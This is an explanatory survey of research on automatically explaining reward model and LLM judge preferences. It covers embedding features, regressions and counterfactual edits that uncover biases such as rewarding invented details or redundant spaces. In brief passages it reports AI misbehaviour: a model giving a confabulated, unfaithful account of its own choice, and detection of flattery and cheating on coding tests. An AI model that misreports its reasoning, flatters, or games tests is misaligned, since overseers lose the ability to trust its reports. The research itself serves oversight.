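# When automatically generated explanations of model preferences predict behavior

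## What does it mean to explain a model's preferences?

Developers of language models depend on other models to tell good responses from bad ones. A reward model scores each response, and training pushes a language model toward responses that score well. An LLM judge is a language model that reads two responses to the same prompt and picks the better one. Neither comes with a list of what it rewards, and researchers have found unintended preferences, such as for longer responses or flattery.

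To generate explanations automatically, one language model, the explainer, analyzes the behavior of another, the target model, and proposes hypotheses in plain language about what drives its choices, such as "this reward model favors answers with bold text". Explainers can easily produce many hypotheses, and many sound reasonable whether or not they are right. Researchers usually test a hypothesis by checking whether someone who knows it can predict the target model's next choices better than someone who doesn't.

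### Preferences as recorded choices

In this research, a "preference" is a regularity in a model's behavior that an observer can record and count. The term does not imply that the model has wants or feelings.

The simplest records of preferences come from comparisons. *Multi-Domain Explainability of Preferences* (Calderon, Ein-Dor and Reichart, 2025) treats human raters, LLM judges and reward models alike. Each receives a question with two responses, and one response is recorded as chosen and the other as rejected. The chosen response is the one a reward model scores higher or an LLM judge names. The LLM judges' records are less reliable because a judge may change its pick when the order of the responses is swapped, which happened in roughly 10 to 30 percent of cases in the study.

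With a chat model, the options can be states of the world. In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Zhou and Ackerman (2026) had seven models repeatedly choose between two outcomes, such as two policy proposals, or lives saved in one country or another. They used these choices to fit a number, called a utility, for each outcome. The larger the gap between two outcomes' utilities, the more often the model picks the outcome with the higher one. The utilities predicted choices not used in the fitting with 94 percent accuracy on average, and with at least 88.9 percent for every model and type of outcome. The models' choices were therefore largely consistent, at least within this kind of questioning.

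A preference can also be a tendency to act one way when nobody has offered a choice. *Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) describes how Google's Gemma-3-27B explained a script containing a function called randomNum, with parameters named max and min. In 26 of 30 responses, the model misstated the range of numbers that the function returns. When the parameters were named a and b instead, it made the mistake in 1 of 30. Researchers can measure this tendency and try to explain it, and the same tests apply to it, though few people would ordinarily call it a preference.

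In all these cases, a model's choices are an imperfect record of its preferences. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) used models' choices to estimate both the weight a model puts on each consideration and the flaws in how it turns those weights into a decision. This combined account predicted new choices better than one that assumed a model acts perfectly on its intended priorities. It also outperformed, by a smaller margin, an account that allowed for flawed decisions but kept the intended priorities. An unexpected choice may therefore be a mistake or a sign of a different preference, and one choice isn't enough to tell which.

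### From scores to probabilities

A reward model's scores have no natural unit. What gives them meaning is a rule that goes back to Bradley and Terry in 1952, and that reward models usually follow in the form set out in *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026):

probability that A is preferred to B = 1 / (1 + e^−(score of A − score of B))

If answer A scores 3.0 and answer B scores 2.0, the difference is 1, and the probability that A is preferred is 1/(1 + e^−1) ≈ 1/1.37, or about 73 percent. Equal scores give 50 percent, a difference of 2 gives 88 percent, and a difference of 3 gives 95 percent. Scores of 103 and 102 would also give 73 percent, because the probability depends only on the difference. Raw scores from different reward models therefore can't be meaningfully compared.

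During training, developers adjust the reward model so that the formula assigns high probability to the picks recorded in its training data, which often come from people. The 73 percent is therefore a forecast of how likely similar raters are to pick A over B. The finished reward model itself ranks A above B every time it scores these two answers.

An explanation of a model's preferences has to name the model, because two models can have opposite preferences over the same responses. *Automatically Finding Reward Model Biases* (Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy, 2026) studied Skywork-V2-8B, a leading reward model with public weights, on questions about plausible-sounding events that never happened. The study compared pairs of answers that differed mainly in whether they contained invented details about the event. The answers with invented details scored 2.52 points higher on average, which corresponds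 to a 93 percent probability of being preferred. An LLM judge shown the same kind of pairs favored the invented details only about 16 percent of the time.

### What an explanation looks like

Most hypotheses about reward models and judges concern an attribute. Wang and colleagues define an attribute as a plain-language description of a feature of a text, together with a procedure for deciding whether a text has that feature. "Well written" would make a poor attribute, since two readers might disagree about whether a text qualifies. "Triple spaces between words" is a good one. On many conversational prompts, Skywork-V2-8B gave higher scores to responses with redundant spaces between the words, which no developer could have wanted.

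*Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning* (Doshi-Velez and Kim, 2017) distinguishes local explanations, which give the reasons for one decision (such as why a bank's system rejected a particular loan application), from global explanations, which describe the patterns a system follows in general. For a reward model, a local explanation gives the reasons it scored one particular response higher than another, and a global explanation describes what it tends to favor across many prompts.

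Researchers can build global explanations from explanations of individual response pairs. In *RewardExplainer* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2026), the explainer compares a higher-scoring response with a lower-scoring one and lists behaviors that might account for the difference. After many pairs, a further step merges the items that mean the same thing. For the reward model RM-Mistral-7B, this produced global statements such as a preference for responses that break a process into an ordered sequence of steps and a preference for friendly, validating conversation. Ordered steps seem to be a sign of quality, but validating conversation could become flattery.

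Calderon and colleagues quantify the difference between local and global explanations. They describe each pair of responses by how the two compare on a list of attributes, give each attribute a weight, and pass the weighted sum through the same S-shaped curve that Bradley and Terry's rule uses. A local explanation is the percentage rise in a response's predicted chance of being chosen when one attribute goes up by one step and everything else stays fixed. A global explanation approximates the average rise, so a weight of 0.1 means the chance rises by about 5 percent on average.

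Even a global explanation holds only over some range of prompts and raters, so a claim such as "favors lists" is incomplete unless it specifies the prompts. Wang and colleagues found that, across a broad mixture of prompts, bold text was the only one of seven formatting features that Skywork-V2-8B favored. On requests for how-to guides, it also strongly favored lists. Movva et al., in *What's in My Human Feedback?*, found that Reddit users prefer jokes and informality, while the annotators behind two other preference datasets disfavor them.

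### Where explanations come from

The most common source of explanations is another language model that reads the target model's inputs and outputs. This approach works on any model that answers queries, but the explaining model sees only what the target wrote.

The target model can also explain itself. Its explanation might draw on information that no outsider has, or it might be a confabulation, made up after the fact. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026) report a clear failure in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*. They gave OpenAI's GPT-5.2 a dilemma in which a car would kill four men if it went straight and four women if it swerved. The model chose to go straight and cited a principle of not taking active measures. When the men and women were swapped, it chose to swerve, contrary to that principle.

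A third source is the target's activations, the internal numbers it computes while processing text. Karvonen and colleagues describe three tools that turn these into words. A sparse autoencoder breaks an activation into a small set of active features, each with a short label. A natural-language autoencoder writes a free-form description of an activation. An activation oracle is a model that takes activations as input and answers questions about them. All three could in principle reveal something that never reaches the output. But a label such as "parameter names" shows only that the model represents a concept, not that the concept drove the behavior.

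### Plausible, faithful and predictive

In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) complained that researchers kept conflating two qualities of explanations. Plausibility is how convincing an explanation is to people, and faithfulness is how accurately it reflects the reasoning that led to the model's output. We can add a third, more practical quality. An explanation is predictive if it helps an observer anticipate what the model will do on other inputs.

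An explanation can sound plausible without predicting a model's preferences. Suppose a reward model scores two answers to a question about repotting a houseplant. The higher-scoring answer gives a reason for every step, while the other just lists the steps. The generated explanation is that the reward model favors answers that give reasons. Most readers would accept this, since giving reasons is a sensible thing to favor and the winning answer does it. Now suppose we test 100 new pairs in which only one answer gives reasons, and that answer scores higher in 51 of them. The explanation then predicts the model's preferences no better than a coin flip. Perhaps the original answer won because it had bold headings, which the explanation left out.

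In *Do Models Explain Themselves?*, Chen, Zhong and colleagues (2023) asked GPT-4 whether it is hard to get a BLT in Casablanca. GPT-4 answered yes, explaining that Morocco is a Muslim-majority country where people seldom eat pork. That explanation implies that pork belly is also hard to find there, but when asked, GPT-4 said it wasn't. Across their experiments, the plausibility of an explanation did not correlate with how often it led to correct predictions of the model's other answers.

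Jacovi and Goldberg conclude that human ratings cannot show whether an explanation is faithful, because anyone who understood the model well enough to judge would not need the explanation. They also doubt that any explanation of a large model will be faithful in every case, because an explanation simplifies and so must be wrong somewhere. They prefer to measure how faithful an explanation is for particular tasks or kinds of input.

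### Why prediction became the usual test

Checking faithfulness directly would mean comparing the explanation with the true cause of the behavior, which researchers rarely know. They know it roughly when they have planted it themselves, for instance by adding a hint to a prompt. For behavior that arises on its own, Karvonen and colleagues do not treat even their own well-supported explanations as correct answers. They grade predictions about how editing the prompt will affect the model's behavior, because anyone can make the edit and check the result.

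The idea of testing explanations by prediction is older than chat models. Doshi-Velez and Kim objected that much work on interpretability rested on "you'll know it when you see it", and proposed testing explanations by what people can do with them. In one of their tests, a person receives an explanation and an input and must predict the model's output. In another, the person also sees the output and must say what change to the input would alter it. Researchers call the quality these tests measure simulatability, and they now often use language models in place of people. Mayne and colleagues adopt the principle that a faithful explanation should help an observer predict the model's behavior on related inputs.

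Whether an explanation helps users do their work is a worse guide to its faithfulness than whether it helps them predict the model's behavior. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words when a model's answer is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would learn when to trust the model and would do better at their work, yet the highlights would not reflect how the model reached its answers. The observer therefore has to predict the target model's behavior, including its mistakes. Even success at that is only indirect evidence of faithfulness. Chen and colleagues note that a faithful explanation can also be useless for prediction, since a model's raw weights are perfectly faithful by definition but no human could predict anything by reading them.

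### Reading the evidence

Correctly predicting the examples that suggested a hypothesis is weak evidence for it. With enough attributes to choose from, an explainer will always find one that fits a few dozen pairs by luck. Researchers therefore test each hypothesis on held-out data, examples that played no part in forming it. Wang and colleagues searched for unwanted preferences on one set of prompts, filtered the candidates on a second, and tested the remaining 17 on a third. Only 10 passed the last test, which required clear evidence both that the reward model favored the attribute and that the LLM judge did not.

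A hypothesis can predict held-out data well and still be wrong about the cause. Suppose that in the houseplant example bold text correctly predicts the winner in 80 of 100 new pairs. Answers with bold text may also be longer, and the model may be scoring them higher for their length. If so, bold text would still predict scores on similar answers, but adding it to short answers would not raise their scores. To test whether bold text itself affects the score, a researcher has to intervene by removing it, leaving everything else unchanged, and scoring the answer again. The edited answer is called a counterfactual.

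Explanations seem to do much better by the predictive standard than by the causal one. Calderon and colleagues, who state that their method is not causal, used weighted attributes to predict held-out choices with 78 percent accuracy, averaged over human raters, nine LLM judges and two reward models. To test explanations causally, He and colleagues added the proposed behavior to the lower-scoring response and removed it from the higher-scoring one. Even after they had trained explainers on feedback from such edits, both edits changed the score as expected for fewer than half of the explanations.

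Accuracy can also make a predictor look better than it is. If nine edits in ten leave the behavior unchanged, a predictor that always answers "no change" is right 90 percent of the time but has learned nothing. Many studies therefore report the AUC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, also written AUROC). It is the probability that a randomly chosen positive case gets a higher rating than a randomly chosen negative one, with ties counting half. For example, a predictor might rate four edits for the chance that they change the target's behavior, giving 0.9 and 0.4 to the two that do and 0.6 and 0.2 to the two that don't. It ranks the edit that changes behavior higher in three of the four possible pairs, so its AUC is 0.75. Guessing gives 0.5, as does always answering "no change", and a perfect ordering gives 1. Since the AUC depends only on the order of the ratings, a high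 AUC does not mean that the stated probabilities are accurate.

*Training Language Models for Introspective Oversight* (2026) used this measure to compare ways of detecting misconduct by Qwen3.6-27B, such as flattery or cheating on coding tests. An outside model that read the transcripts averaged 0.828, an activation oracle averaged 0.796, and questioning Qwen directly averaged 0.776. Qwen reached 0.907 after training in a separate role whose only job was to answer questions about its own behavior accurately.

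## How does a language model find patterns in another model's choices?

Giving an explainer a large set of choices and asking what the winners have in common is the obvious method, but it becomes unreliable when there is a lot to read. In *Interpretable Feature Discovery from Unstructured Data Using LLMs and Statistical Choice Models*, Arnaudo, Bennouna and Martin (2026) generated 200 cover letters that differed in 16 known ways relevant to hiring, such as years of experience and the prestige of the applicant's school. When they gave OpenAI's GPT-5.4 the letters and asked which features distinguished them, it missed some and merged others. They found all 16 by instead having a model compare letters two at a time and using a statistical procedure to combine its comments.

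Most methods for explaining preferences also work from pairs of responses. They describe in words how the preferred response differs from the rejected one, then fit a regression to see which differences predict the choice.

### Turning response pairs into features

Movva et al. developed one such method to explain seven datasets in which a voter, usually a person, had picked the better of two responses. The procedure doesn't require a human voter, and other researchers have since run it on models' choices.

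First, an embedding model converts each response into a list of 1,536 numbers, called an embedding. Texts with similar meanings get similar lists. Subtracting response B's embedding from response A's gives 1,536 new numbers that represent how the two responses differ. A person can't interpret these numbers, because no single one stands for a recognizable quality such as politeness.

A sparse autoencoder makes the difference readable by expressing it as a combination of a few recurring differences. It is a small neural network with two halves. The first half, the encoder, computes 32 weighted sums of the 1,536 numbers. These sums are the features. The encoder keeps only the strongest ones, about four per pair on average, and sets the rest to zero. The second half, the decoder, rebuilds the original difference from the few that remain:

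embedding of A − embedding of B ≈ z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + … + z₃₂d₃₂

Here each z is the value of one feature for this pair, and each d is that feature's list of 1,536 numbers, which is the same for every pair. Training adjusts both halves to make the rebuilt differences as close as possible to the real ones. Since only about four features can be active at once, the error is smallest when each feature captures a difference that recurs across many pairs, such as one response using emojis and the other not. z is positive when response A has more of the feature and negative when B does.

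Thirty-two features is very few compared with the tens of thousands researchers need when they use sparse autoencoders to study the inside of a language model, but two responses to the same prompt differ in far fewer ways. Raising the number to 128 did not improve predictions of the votes, though on one dataset it increased the number of distinct features found from 24 to 72.

### Putting the features into words

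At this point, a feature is only a number. To describe it, Movva et al. show GPT-5 five pairs in which the feature is especially strong and ask what most clearly distinguishes the two responses. They repeat this with different examples until they have five candidate descriptions, such as "mentions environmental sustainability".

A second model, GPT-5-mini, then checks each description on 300 held-out pairs. For each pair, it labels which response fits the description better, or that neither does. A description's fidelity is the correlation between these labels and the feature's values. Movva et al. keep the description with the highest fidelity of the five, and drop the feature if that correlation could easily be due to chance.

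With the sparse autoencoder, an average of 19.6 of the 32 features pass. When Movva et al. instead used principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the directions in which data vary most, only 4.9 passed. This suggests that limiting each pair to a few active features makes the features describable.

However, a description can pass this test and still fit its feature only loosely. With 300 pairs and 32 features to test, a correlation of about 0.18 is enough to pass, and the average fidelity was 0.33. Movva et al. advise treating descriptions as a starting point and reading pairs with a range of feature values to identify the pattern.

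### Which features predict the choice

So far the procedure hasn't used the votes at all. It has found what Movva et al. call measurable preferences, meaning the ways in which the paired responses differ and on which a voter could therefore show a preference. The last step looks for expressed preferences, the differences that predict which response the voter picked. For each feature, they fit a logistic regression:

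probability that A is chosen = 1 / (1 + e^−(α + βz + γℓ))

This is the same S-shaped curve as in Bradley and Terry's rule. Here z is the feature's value and ℓ is the difference in word count between the responses, both rescaled to have an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Fitting sets α, β and γ to match the votes as closely as possible. A positive β means voters tend to choose responses with more of the feature.

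Suppose β is 0.5 and A has a 50 percent chance of winning when z is 0. Raising z to 1 multiplies the odds that A wins by e^0.5, or about 1.65, which raises the probability to 62 percent.

The length term keeps a feature such as "gives specific details" from getting credit for votes that really went to the longer response.

Movva et al. also report each effect as a change in win rate. On LMArena, a website where users vote between two chatbots' answers, refusing the request lowered the predicted win rate by 31 percentage points. This is the difference between pairs in which A refuses and pairs in which B does. Since the labels A and B are random, it implies that a refusal wins roughly 35 percent of the time against a response of equal length that doesn't refuse. Headings, lists and bold text raised the win rate by 19 points. Many of the losing refusals were correct responses to toxic requests,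 and Movva et al. reversed some of those votes before training a reward model on them.

### How well this works on human votes

To measure how much the features capture together, Movva et al. used all of them to predict human votes and got an average AUC of 0.672 over five datasets. A reward model they trained on the same data reached 0.766, which serves as an estimate of the best achievable result because human votes are too noisy to predict perfectly.

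The averages combine datasets with very different gaps between the features and the reward model. On LMArena, the features scored 0.700 and the reward model 0.716. On HH-RLHF, a dataset of votes on helpfulness and harmlessness, the features scored 0.587 and the reward model 0.789. One likely reason is that the features describe the responses and ignore the prompt, so they can't capture whether a response suits the question.

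Reducing the data to 32 features accounts for only part of the gap to the reward model. A regression on all 1,536 embedding differences averages about 0.70 on the same five datasets, so roughly two-thirds of the gap is present before the sparse autoencoder is applied.

These scores are also weaker evidence about the descriptions than they seem. The regression predicts votes from the features' numerical values, which come from the embeddings, and never uses the descriptions. Someone who had only the descriptions might predict worse, particularly where a description fits its feature loosely.

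Movva et al. have other evidence that the descriptions are meaningful. Some annotators in the Community Alignment dataset had written down why they chose a response. An LLM judge compared 5,000 of these explanations with the descriptions of the four features active for that pair of responses, and found at least one match in 60.4 percent of cases. When it used the descriptions of four random inactive features instead, it found a match in 33.3 percent.

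The features therefore often pick out something the annotator mentioned. But the judge had instructions to ignore direction, so an annotator who praised a response for discussing AI would match the feature "does not discuss AI". The comparison shows that the features are relevant to people's reasons, but not that the regression correctly identifies what people reward.

### The same procedure on a model's choices

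*Automated Concept Discovery for LLM-as-a-Judge Preference Analysis* (Wedgwood, Yadav and Smith, 2026) applied the procedure to three LLM judges: GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash. Each judge chose between the responses in 27,734 pairs from datasets that also contained human votes. The study compared the sparse autoencoder with four alternatives that each produced 32 features.

| How the features were found | Features with a description that passed | AUC across the three judges |
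|---|---|---|
| PCA on embedding differences | 4 | 0.63–0.67 |
| Sparse autoencoder on embedding differences | 18 | 0.61–0.66 |
| Larger sparse autoencoder, keeping the 32 most predictive features | 7–17 | 0.63–0.67 |
| Network trained to predict the judge, then PCA | 0–4 | 0.81–0.84 |
| Network trained to predict the judge, then sparse autoencoder | 4–6 | 0.81–0.84 |

The procedure works about as well on models as on people. It gave usable descriptions for 18 of the 32 features, and the AUC was 0.61 to 0.66. That may overstate what the 18 contribute, since the AUC counts all 32 features. For the last two rows of the table, Wedgwood and colleagues trained a small neural network to predict a judge's choices from the embeddings of the prompt and responses, and took the features from inside that network. Predictions improved greatly, but hardly any of the features could be put into words. The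 original procedure therefore doesn't capture much of what can be predicted from the text about these judges' choices.

The readable features still showed differences between the judges and people. All three models favored responses that focus on concrete structures and measurable processes over ones that embrace flexibility and uncertainty, while human voters tended to prefer the latter. On questions from a Reddit legal advice forum, people liked answers that pointed to outside resources, but GPT-5.1 strongly disfavored them.

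No description of the responses can explain all of a judge's behavior. For example, Claude Sonnet 4.5 picked the second response 61 percent of the time, even though the order was random.

### Proposing and scoring attributes in words

Calderon and colleagues use a language model instead of embeddings. Their explainer, Gemini-1.5-Pro, reads batches of response pairs and proposes attributes that may explain why one response was preferred to the other. The pairs come from eight domains: five groups of Reddit forums on subjects such as travel, food and law, plus programming questions, a safety dataset and a general-purpose dataset. After merging duplicate attributes, the explainer defines what high and low scores on each one mean.

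For every pair, the same model then records a label for each relevant attribute: 1 if the first response fits the definition better, −1 if the second does, and 0 if they are equal. The regression's only inputs are these labels, so its predictions depend on the written definitions. As a check, six people each labeled 400 cases, and 85 percent of the time the model's labels were at least as close to the majority view as a human annotator's.

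A preference that matters in one domain may be irrelevant in another, so the regression splits each weight in two:

weight in a domain = shared weight + adjustment for that domain

If clarity has a shared weight of 0.10 and an adjustment of 0.05 for legal questions, its weight for those questions is 0.15, so one step up in clarity raises the chance of being chosen by about 7.5 percent on average. An attribute gets a shared weight only if the explainer proposed it in at least half the domains. The fitting procedure penalizes large weights, which sets many of them to exactly zero and keeps the explanation short. It also requires the shared weights to predict well without the adjustments, so that they can be applied in domains that were not used to fit the regression.

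These predictions were correct for about 66 percent of human votes, 70 percent of the two reward models' choices, and between 78 and 85 percent of the nine LLM judges' choices. The figure for humans is better than it looks, since the strongest LLM judge in the study, which combined eight runs with ten examples each, also agreed with people 66 percent of the time.

The high accuracy on LLM judges may be partly due to an LLM having labeled the attributes. Gemini's judgment of which of two responses is clearer could be influenced by which one it prefers overall, and other LLMs tend to prefer the same responses. This can't fully explain the accuracy, though, because the regression agreed with its targets more than any two of the models agreed with each other, so it must have captured something specific to each model.

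The domain adjustments mattered little for prediction. In familiar domains, they raised average accuracy by 0.7 percentage points over a regression that used shared weights alone. The full method's accuracy was 1.2 points lower on a domain left out of the fitting. Yet attributes specific to one domain often rank highest in the lists that a reader would see, so two explanations can look different and still predict almost equally well.

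Among the shared attributes, accuracy and factuality ranked near the top for GPT-4o but had no weight for people. Calderon and colleagues suggest that the voters, who were mostly Reddit users, reward answers that sound expert because they can't easily check the facts.

They also tested whether the explanations could help a model write responses that a judge prefers. They took the four attributes with the largest weights for a judge and told another model to consider them when answering. With Gemini-1.5-Pro as judge and GPT-4o-mini writing the responses, the guided responses won 86 percent of comparisons with ordinary ones, counting each tie as half a win. Responses guided by four random attributes won 65 percent.

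For QRM, a reward model, the figures were 55 and 44 percent. This is stronger evidence than predicting existing choices, because the attributes helped produce new responses that the judge preferred. But a model told to consider four attributes may also change many other things in its responses, so the test can't show which change led to the judge's preference.

### Earlier and later variants

Two methods from 2024 have a similar structure. *Inverse Constitutional AI* (Findeis, Hüllermeier and colleagues, 2024) looks for a short list of principles, such as "select the more polite output", from which a language model can reconstruct the original choices. An explainer proposes principles for one pair at a time. The method then groups similar proposals, keeps one from each group, and tests how often each principle picks the actual winner. It drops principles that pick the loser more often than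 the winner, and those that apply to fewer than a tenth of the pairs. When Findeis and colleagues skipped this testing, performance fell on every dataset they tried, and it fell more than when they left out any other step.

The principles are most informative when the choices go against a language model's own inclinations. Findeis and colleagues reversed the human votes in one dataset, so that the worse response counted as the winner. When GPT-4o was asked only to pick the better response, its choices matched the reversed votes 27 percent of the time. When it was also given principles derived from 65 of the reversed votes, its choices matched 66 percent of new reversed votes.

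The principles did not improve predictions of the original votes, because GPT-4o already shared most of the voters' preferences. Even an entirely correct list of principles could therefore fail to help a predictor that would have made the same choices without it.

Movva et al. compared this method with their own by taking the top ten features from each on five datasets. Of their 50 features, 43 significantly predicted the votes, compared with 28 of the 50 principles from the other method. The principles tended to be general, such as answering the question with specifics, and none captured the LMArena voters' preference for unsafe responses. Still, 21 principles remained significant when both sets were included in one regression, so each method finds patterns that the other misses.

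*VibeCheck* (Dunlap, Mandal and colleagues, 2024) starts from the differences between two models' writing. GPT-4o reads small batches of the models' responses and proposes scales such as formal to friendly. Two LLM judges place each pair of responses on each scale, and the method discards scales on which the judges disagree too much or the models hardly differ. The method then proposes new scales for the pairs it got wrong.

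For Llama-3-70B and GPT-4, the resulting scales were 80 percent accurate at identifying which model had written a response, but only 61 percent accurate at predicting which response users preferred. So a difference between two models' responses can be easy to spot and still have little effect on which one users prefer.

VibeCheck also misses differences that its explainer can't detect. On a dataset that compared ChatGPT's answers with people's, it found most of the differences that human readers had reported, but it missed, for example, that ChatGPT sometimes made up facts.

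In *From Weights to Words*, Wojtowicz, Nayak and Andreas (2026) instead have a language model list reasons for choosing each of two options before anyone has chosen. The model condenses these reasons into 10 or 15 dimensions, such as privacy for moral dilemmas or emotional depth for movies. For each dimension, the model compares options, and a regression finds the direction in the embeddings that best matches those comparisons. Fitting a new person's choices then requires estimating only ten or so weights instead of thousands.

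This helps when there are few choices to learn from. In experiments with people who each made 20 choices, the method predicted held-out choices more accurately than the same number of random directions did, by 8.1 percentage points for moral dilemmas and 6.8 points for movies. PCA did equally well on movies, so at least for movies, the benefit comes from having a small set of informative dimensions, whether or not they have names.

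The method has so far been less useful for comparing chatbot responses. Its 15 dimensions covered only 6 percent of the variation between responses, compared with 14 to 17 percent in the other domains. Wojtowicz and colleagues also did not test whether the dimensions predict anyone's choices between responses.

How much people like an explanation may not show how well it predicts. In one version of the movie experiment, participants could confirm or remove preferences that the model had inferred about them. They clearly favored the summaries that used this feedback, even though the feedback had not made predictions more accurate.

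### What the choices can't reveal

All these methods find features that correlate with a choice but may not cause it. In the Community Alignment dataset, emphasizing environmental sustainability lowered a response's win rate by 34 points. When Movva et al. read the examples, they found that the prompts were about things like outfits for a formal event or building a website, and the losing responses had brought up sustainability when nobody had asked. This is a simpler explanation than that the annotators don't care about the environment, which would be surprising because about three-quarters of them placed themselves in the political center or on the left. "Annotators dislike sustainability" predicts the votes in this dataset, but it could easily fail on questions about climate policy.

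Adding controls to the regression helps only with alternative explanations that researchers have thought of and measured. Movva et al. control for length but not for irrelevance to the prompt. Findeis et al. point out that several lists of principles may explain the same choices equally well, in which case researchers need counterfactuals to find out which is right.

The other limit is how much the responses in each pair differ. If both responses in every pair express secular values, or both express traditional ones, the votes can't show which the voter prefers. Two of the datasets that Movva et al. studied show how much this limit matters. Annotators for both datasets followed the same instruction to start conversations about values.

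In PRISM, the responses came from 21 different models and differed mainly in style, tone and whether they engaged with the question. In Community Alignment, a single model wrote four responses to each prompt, with instructions to make their values diverse. These responses differed mainly in content, such as whether they raised social justice or gave practical suggestions. Analyzing PRISM alone could therefore show much more about how voters react to evasive answers than about the content they favor.

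Wang and colleagues discovered that the reward model Skywork-V2-8B has a preference for redundant spaces, which likewise would never show up in a dataset where every response has normal spacing. Methods based on embeddings also miss any difference between responses that the embeddings don't represent. Movva et al. removed questions with objectively correct answers from their data partly because embeddings are unlikely to record whether an answer is right. Their method might therefore overlook a preference for invented facts.

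Finding and describing the features doesn't require votes, so researchers can check for missing differences before anyone votes. If no pairs differ on an attribute they care about, they can generate new pairs that do. This creates a lot of work for human voters, who have to read every new pair, but a reward model can easily score thousands of them.

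## How can a proposed preference be tested by editing the response?

Researchers edit responses to find out whether an attribute affects a reward model's score or merely accompanies high scores. A language model, called the rewriter, adds the attribute to responses that lack it or removes it from responses that have it. If the reward model favors the attribute, adding it should raise the score and removing it should lower the score, on average across many prompts. The test depends on the rewriter changing nothing else, which is hard to guarantee.

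### Editing along a fixed list

*Interpreting Language Reward Models via Contrastive Explanations* (Jiang, Bewley and colleagues, 2024) tests 15 attributes chosen in advance, including clarity, harmlessness and verbosity. For each pair of responses, GPT-4o picks out the words relevant to one attribute, then rewrites the text around those words to make the winning response worse on that attribute or the losing response better. An attribute influences the reward model's preference if these edits often reverse it.

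One test of this method used three small reward models, only one of which had trained on a dataset about harmful requests. On pairs from that dataset, this model was the most distinctive of the three, and the attributes that most often reversed its preference mainly concerned harm and refusal, which is some evidence that the edits measure something real. The edits also exposed an undesirable preference. When a user asked about betting on dog fights, the model scored a refusal higher after the rewriter had made the refusal disrespectful to the user. Two larger reward models, with 8 billion parameters each, had similar preferences.

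A small effect can reverse a preference if the two scores were close to begin with, while a large effect may go unnoticed if they were far apart. The method also can't find a preference that isn't on the list, such as one for triple spaces between words, which nobody would have thought to include.

### Searching without a list

Wang and colleagues instead have a language model propose the hypotheses, and test each one by editing. They measure how strongly the reward model favors an attribute by the average change in score:

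reward model's bias = average of (score with the attribute − score without it)

An LLM judge gives no score, so for the judge they use a win rate on the same pairs:

judge's bias = share of pairs in which the judge picks the version with the attribute

Suppose that adding an attribute to three responses changes their reward model scores by 0.8, −0.1 and 0.9, and that the judge prefers the edited version of only one. The reward model's bias is the average change, 0.53, and the judge's is the fraction of edited versions it prefers, 0.33. If the attribute had no effect on either model, these would average 0 for the reward model and 0.5 for the judge.

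The search looks for attributes that the reward model favors and the judge, Claude Sonnet 4.5, does not. The judge's judgments only help separate unwanted preferences from sensible ones, such as a preference for correct answers. They don't show whether the reward model has the preference.

Wang and colleagues run the search separately on 20 topics, such as debugging Python code, interpreting dreams and brainstorming TikTok videos. A preference may apply only to certain prompts. Skywork-V2-8B, for example, prefers lists only for how-to guides.

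For each topic, six language models of different sizes write responses, and the reward model scores them. Wang and colleagues then reverse the scores and give the explainer several responses to the same prompt, sorted by reversed score. The explainer names features that are more common among the responses that appear to score low, which are the ones the reward model scored highest. This encourages the explainer to look for flaws, and any flaw it finds may be one that the reward model rewards.

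The search starts with 64 hypotheses and tests them by editing responses to a random sample of prompts. It drops up to 40 percent of them because they raise the reward model's score too little, and up to 30 percent because they appeal too much to the judge. From the rest, it keeps the 16 with the best combinations of the two measures. The explainer then writes four variations on each of these for the next round, using the past results of that hypothesis and the earlier ones it came from. The search tests 320 hypotheses over five rounds and keeps ten at the end.

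To see whether repeated revision helps, Wang and colleagues also tried spreading 320 hypotheses over three rounds, or testing them all in one. Five rounds worked best and one worked worst, but they ran each version only once, and only six topics produced any hypotheses to compare.

### What the explainer misses

A search like this can fail without anyone noticing, because nobody knows all of a reward model's preferences. Wang and colleagues therefore planted preferences by adding a fixed bonus to the score of every response that had a particular attribute: an opening such as "Sure", section headers, or a list. They also added random noise to represent everything else that affects a score, and checked whether the explainer proposed the planted attribute.

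The explainer could propose the rewarded attribute even when the noise in the scores was much larger than the bonus. Scores that noisy carry little information, so the explainer can't have relied on them much. Its proposal probably came from the responses themselves or from a prior expectation that the attribute would matter. That is acceptable for a first step, since the edits can rule out bad guesses, but an untested proposal is weak evidence.

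The explainer did much better when many responses had the attribute and many lacked it than when nearly all or nearly none had it. Each result comes from only ten runs, so the exact rates are uncertain. The planted attributes were also easy to spot, so the results don't show how often the explainer would miss a subtle one.

### How the search arrived at triple spaces

The explainer has difficulty with rare attributes, which makes the discovery of "triple spaces between words" more surprising. Wang and colleagues found this attribute in 0.0 percent of the sampled responses, so the explainer is unlikely to have copied it from one.

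The hypothesis developed over four generations. After an earlier version survived a round of edits, the explainer wrote variations on it, the most successful of these survived another round, and so on. At each step, the rewriter can add an attribute that none of the original responses had, so the search can move away from what language models normally write. The reward model's scores guide the search, because variations that raise the scores more are more likely to survive.

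The final hypothesis is unusually easy to test because the edit changes only the spaces between words. In one example, a user asks whether a senator accused of corruption should step aside. The original and edited answers have the same words in the same order, so a change in tone or content can't explain a difference in score. The edit doesn't show why the spaces raise the reward model's score, though. The model might, for instance, treat the response as longer.

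### From 17 candidates to 10

Seventeen hypotheses, from seven of the 20 topics, reached the final test on new prompts. The features they covered included ending with "Hope this helps!", claiming to learn continuously from interactions, and offering a silent version of every TikTok idea.

For the final test, three rewriters from different companies edited the responses: GPT-5-mini, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Grok 4.1 Fast. Each rewriter's edits gave a separate p-value, which is the probability of seeing an effect at least that large if there were none. Wang and colleagues wanted evidence from at least two of the three in case one rewriter had made a mistake, so they took the middle p-value and doubled it.

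They then applied a Bonferroni correction, multiplying the resulting p-value by 17, the number of hypotheses in the test. Without this correction, 17 independent tests at a threshold of 0.01 would have about a 16 percent chance of producing at least one false positive if none of the hypotheses were true.

Suppose the three p-values for a hypothesis are 0.0001, 0.0002 and 0.3. Doubling the middle one gives 0.0004, and multiplying by 17 gives 0.0068. This is below 0.01, so the hypothesis passes even though the third rewriter's edits had no clear effect.

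Ten hypotheses passed for both the reward model and the judge. The other seven may still be right about the reward model, because a hypothesis also fails if the judge shows no clear preference.

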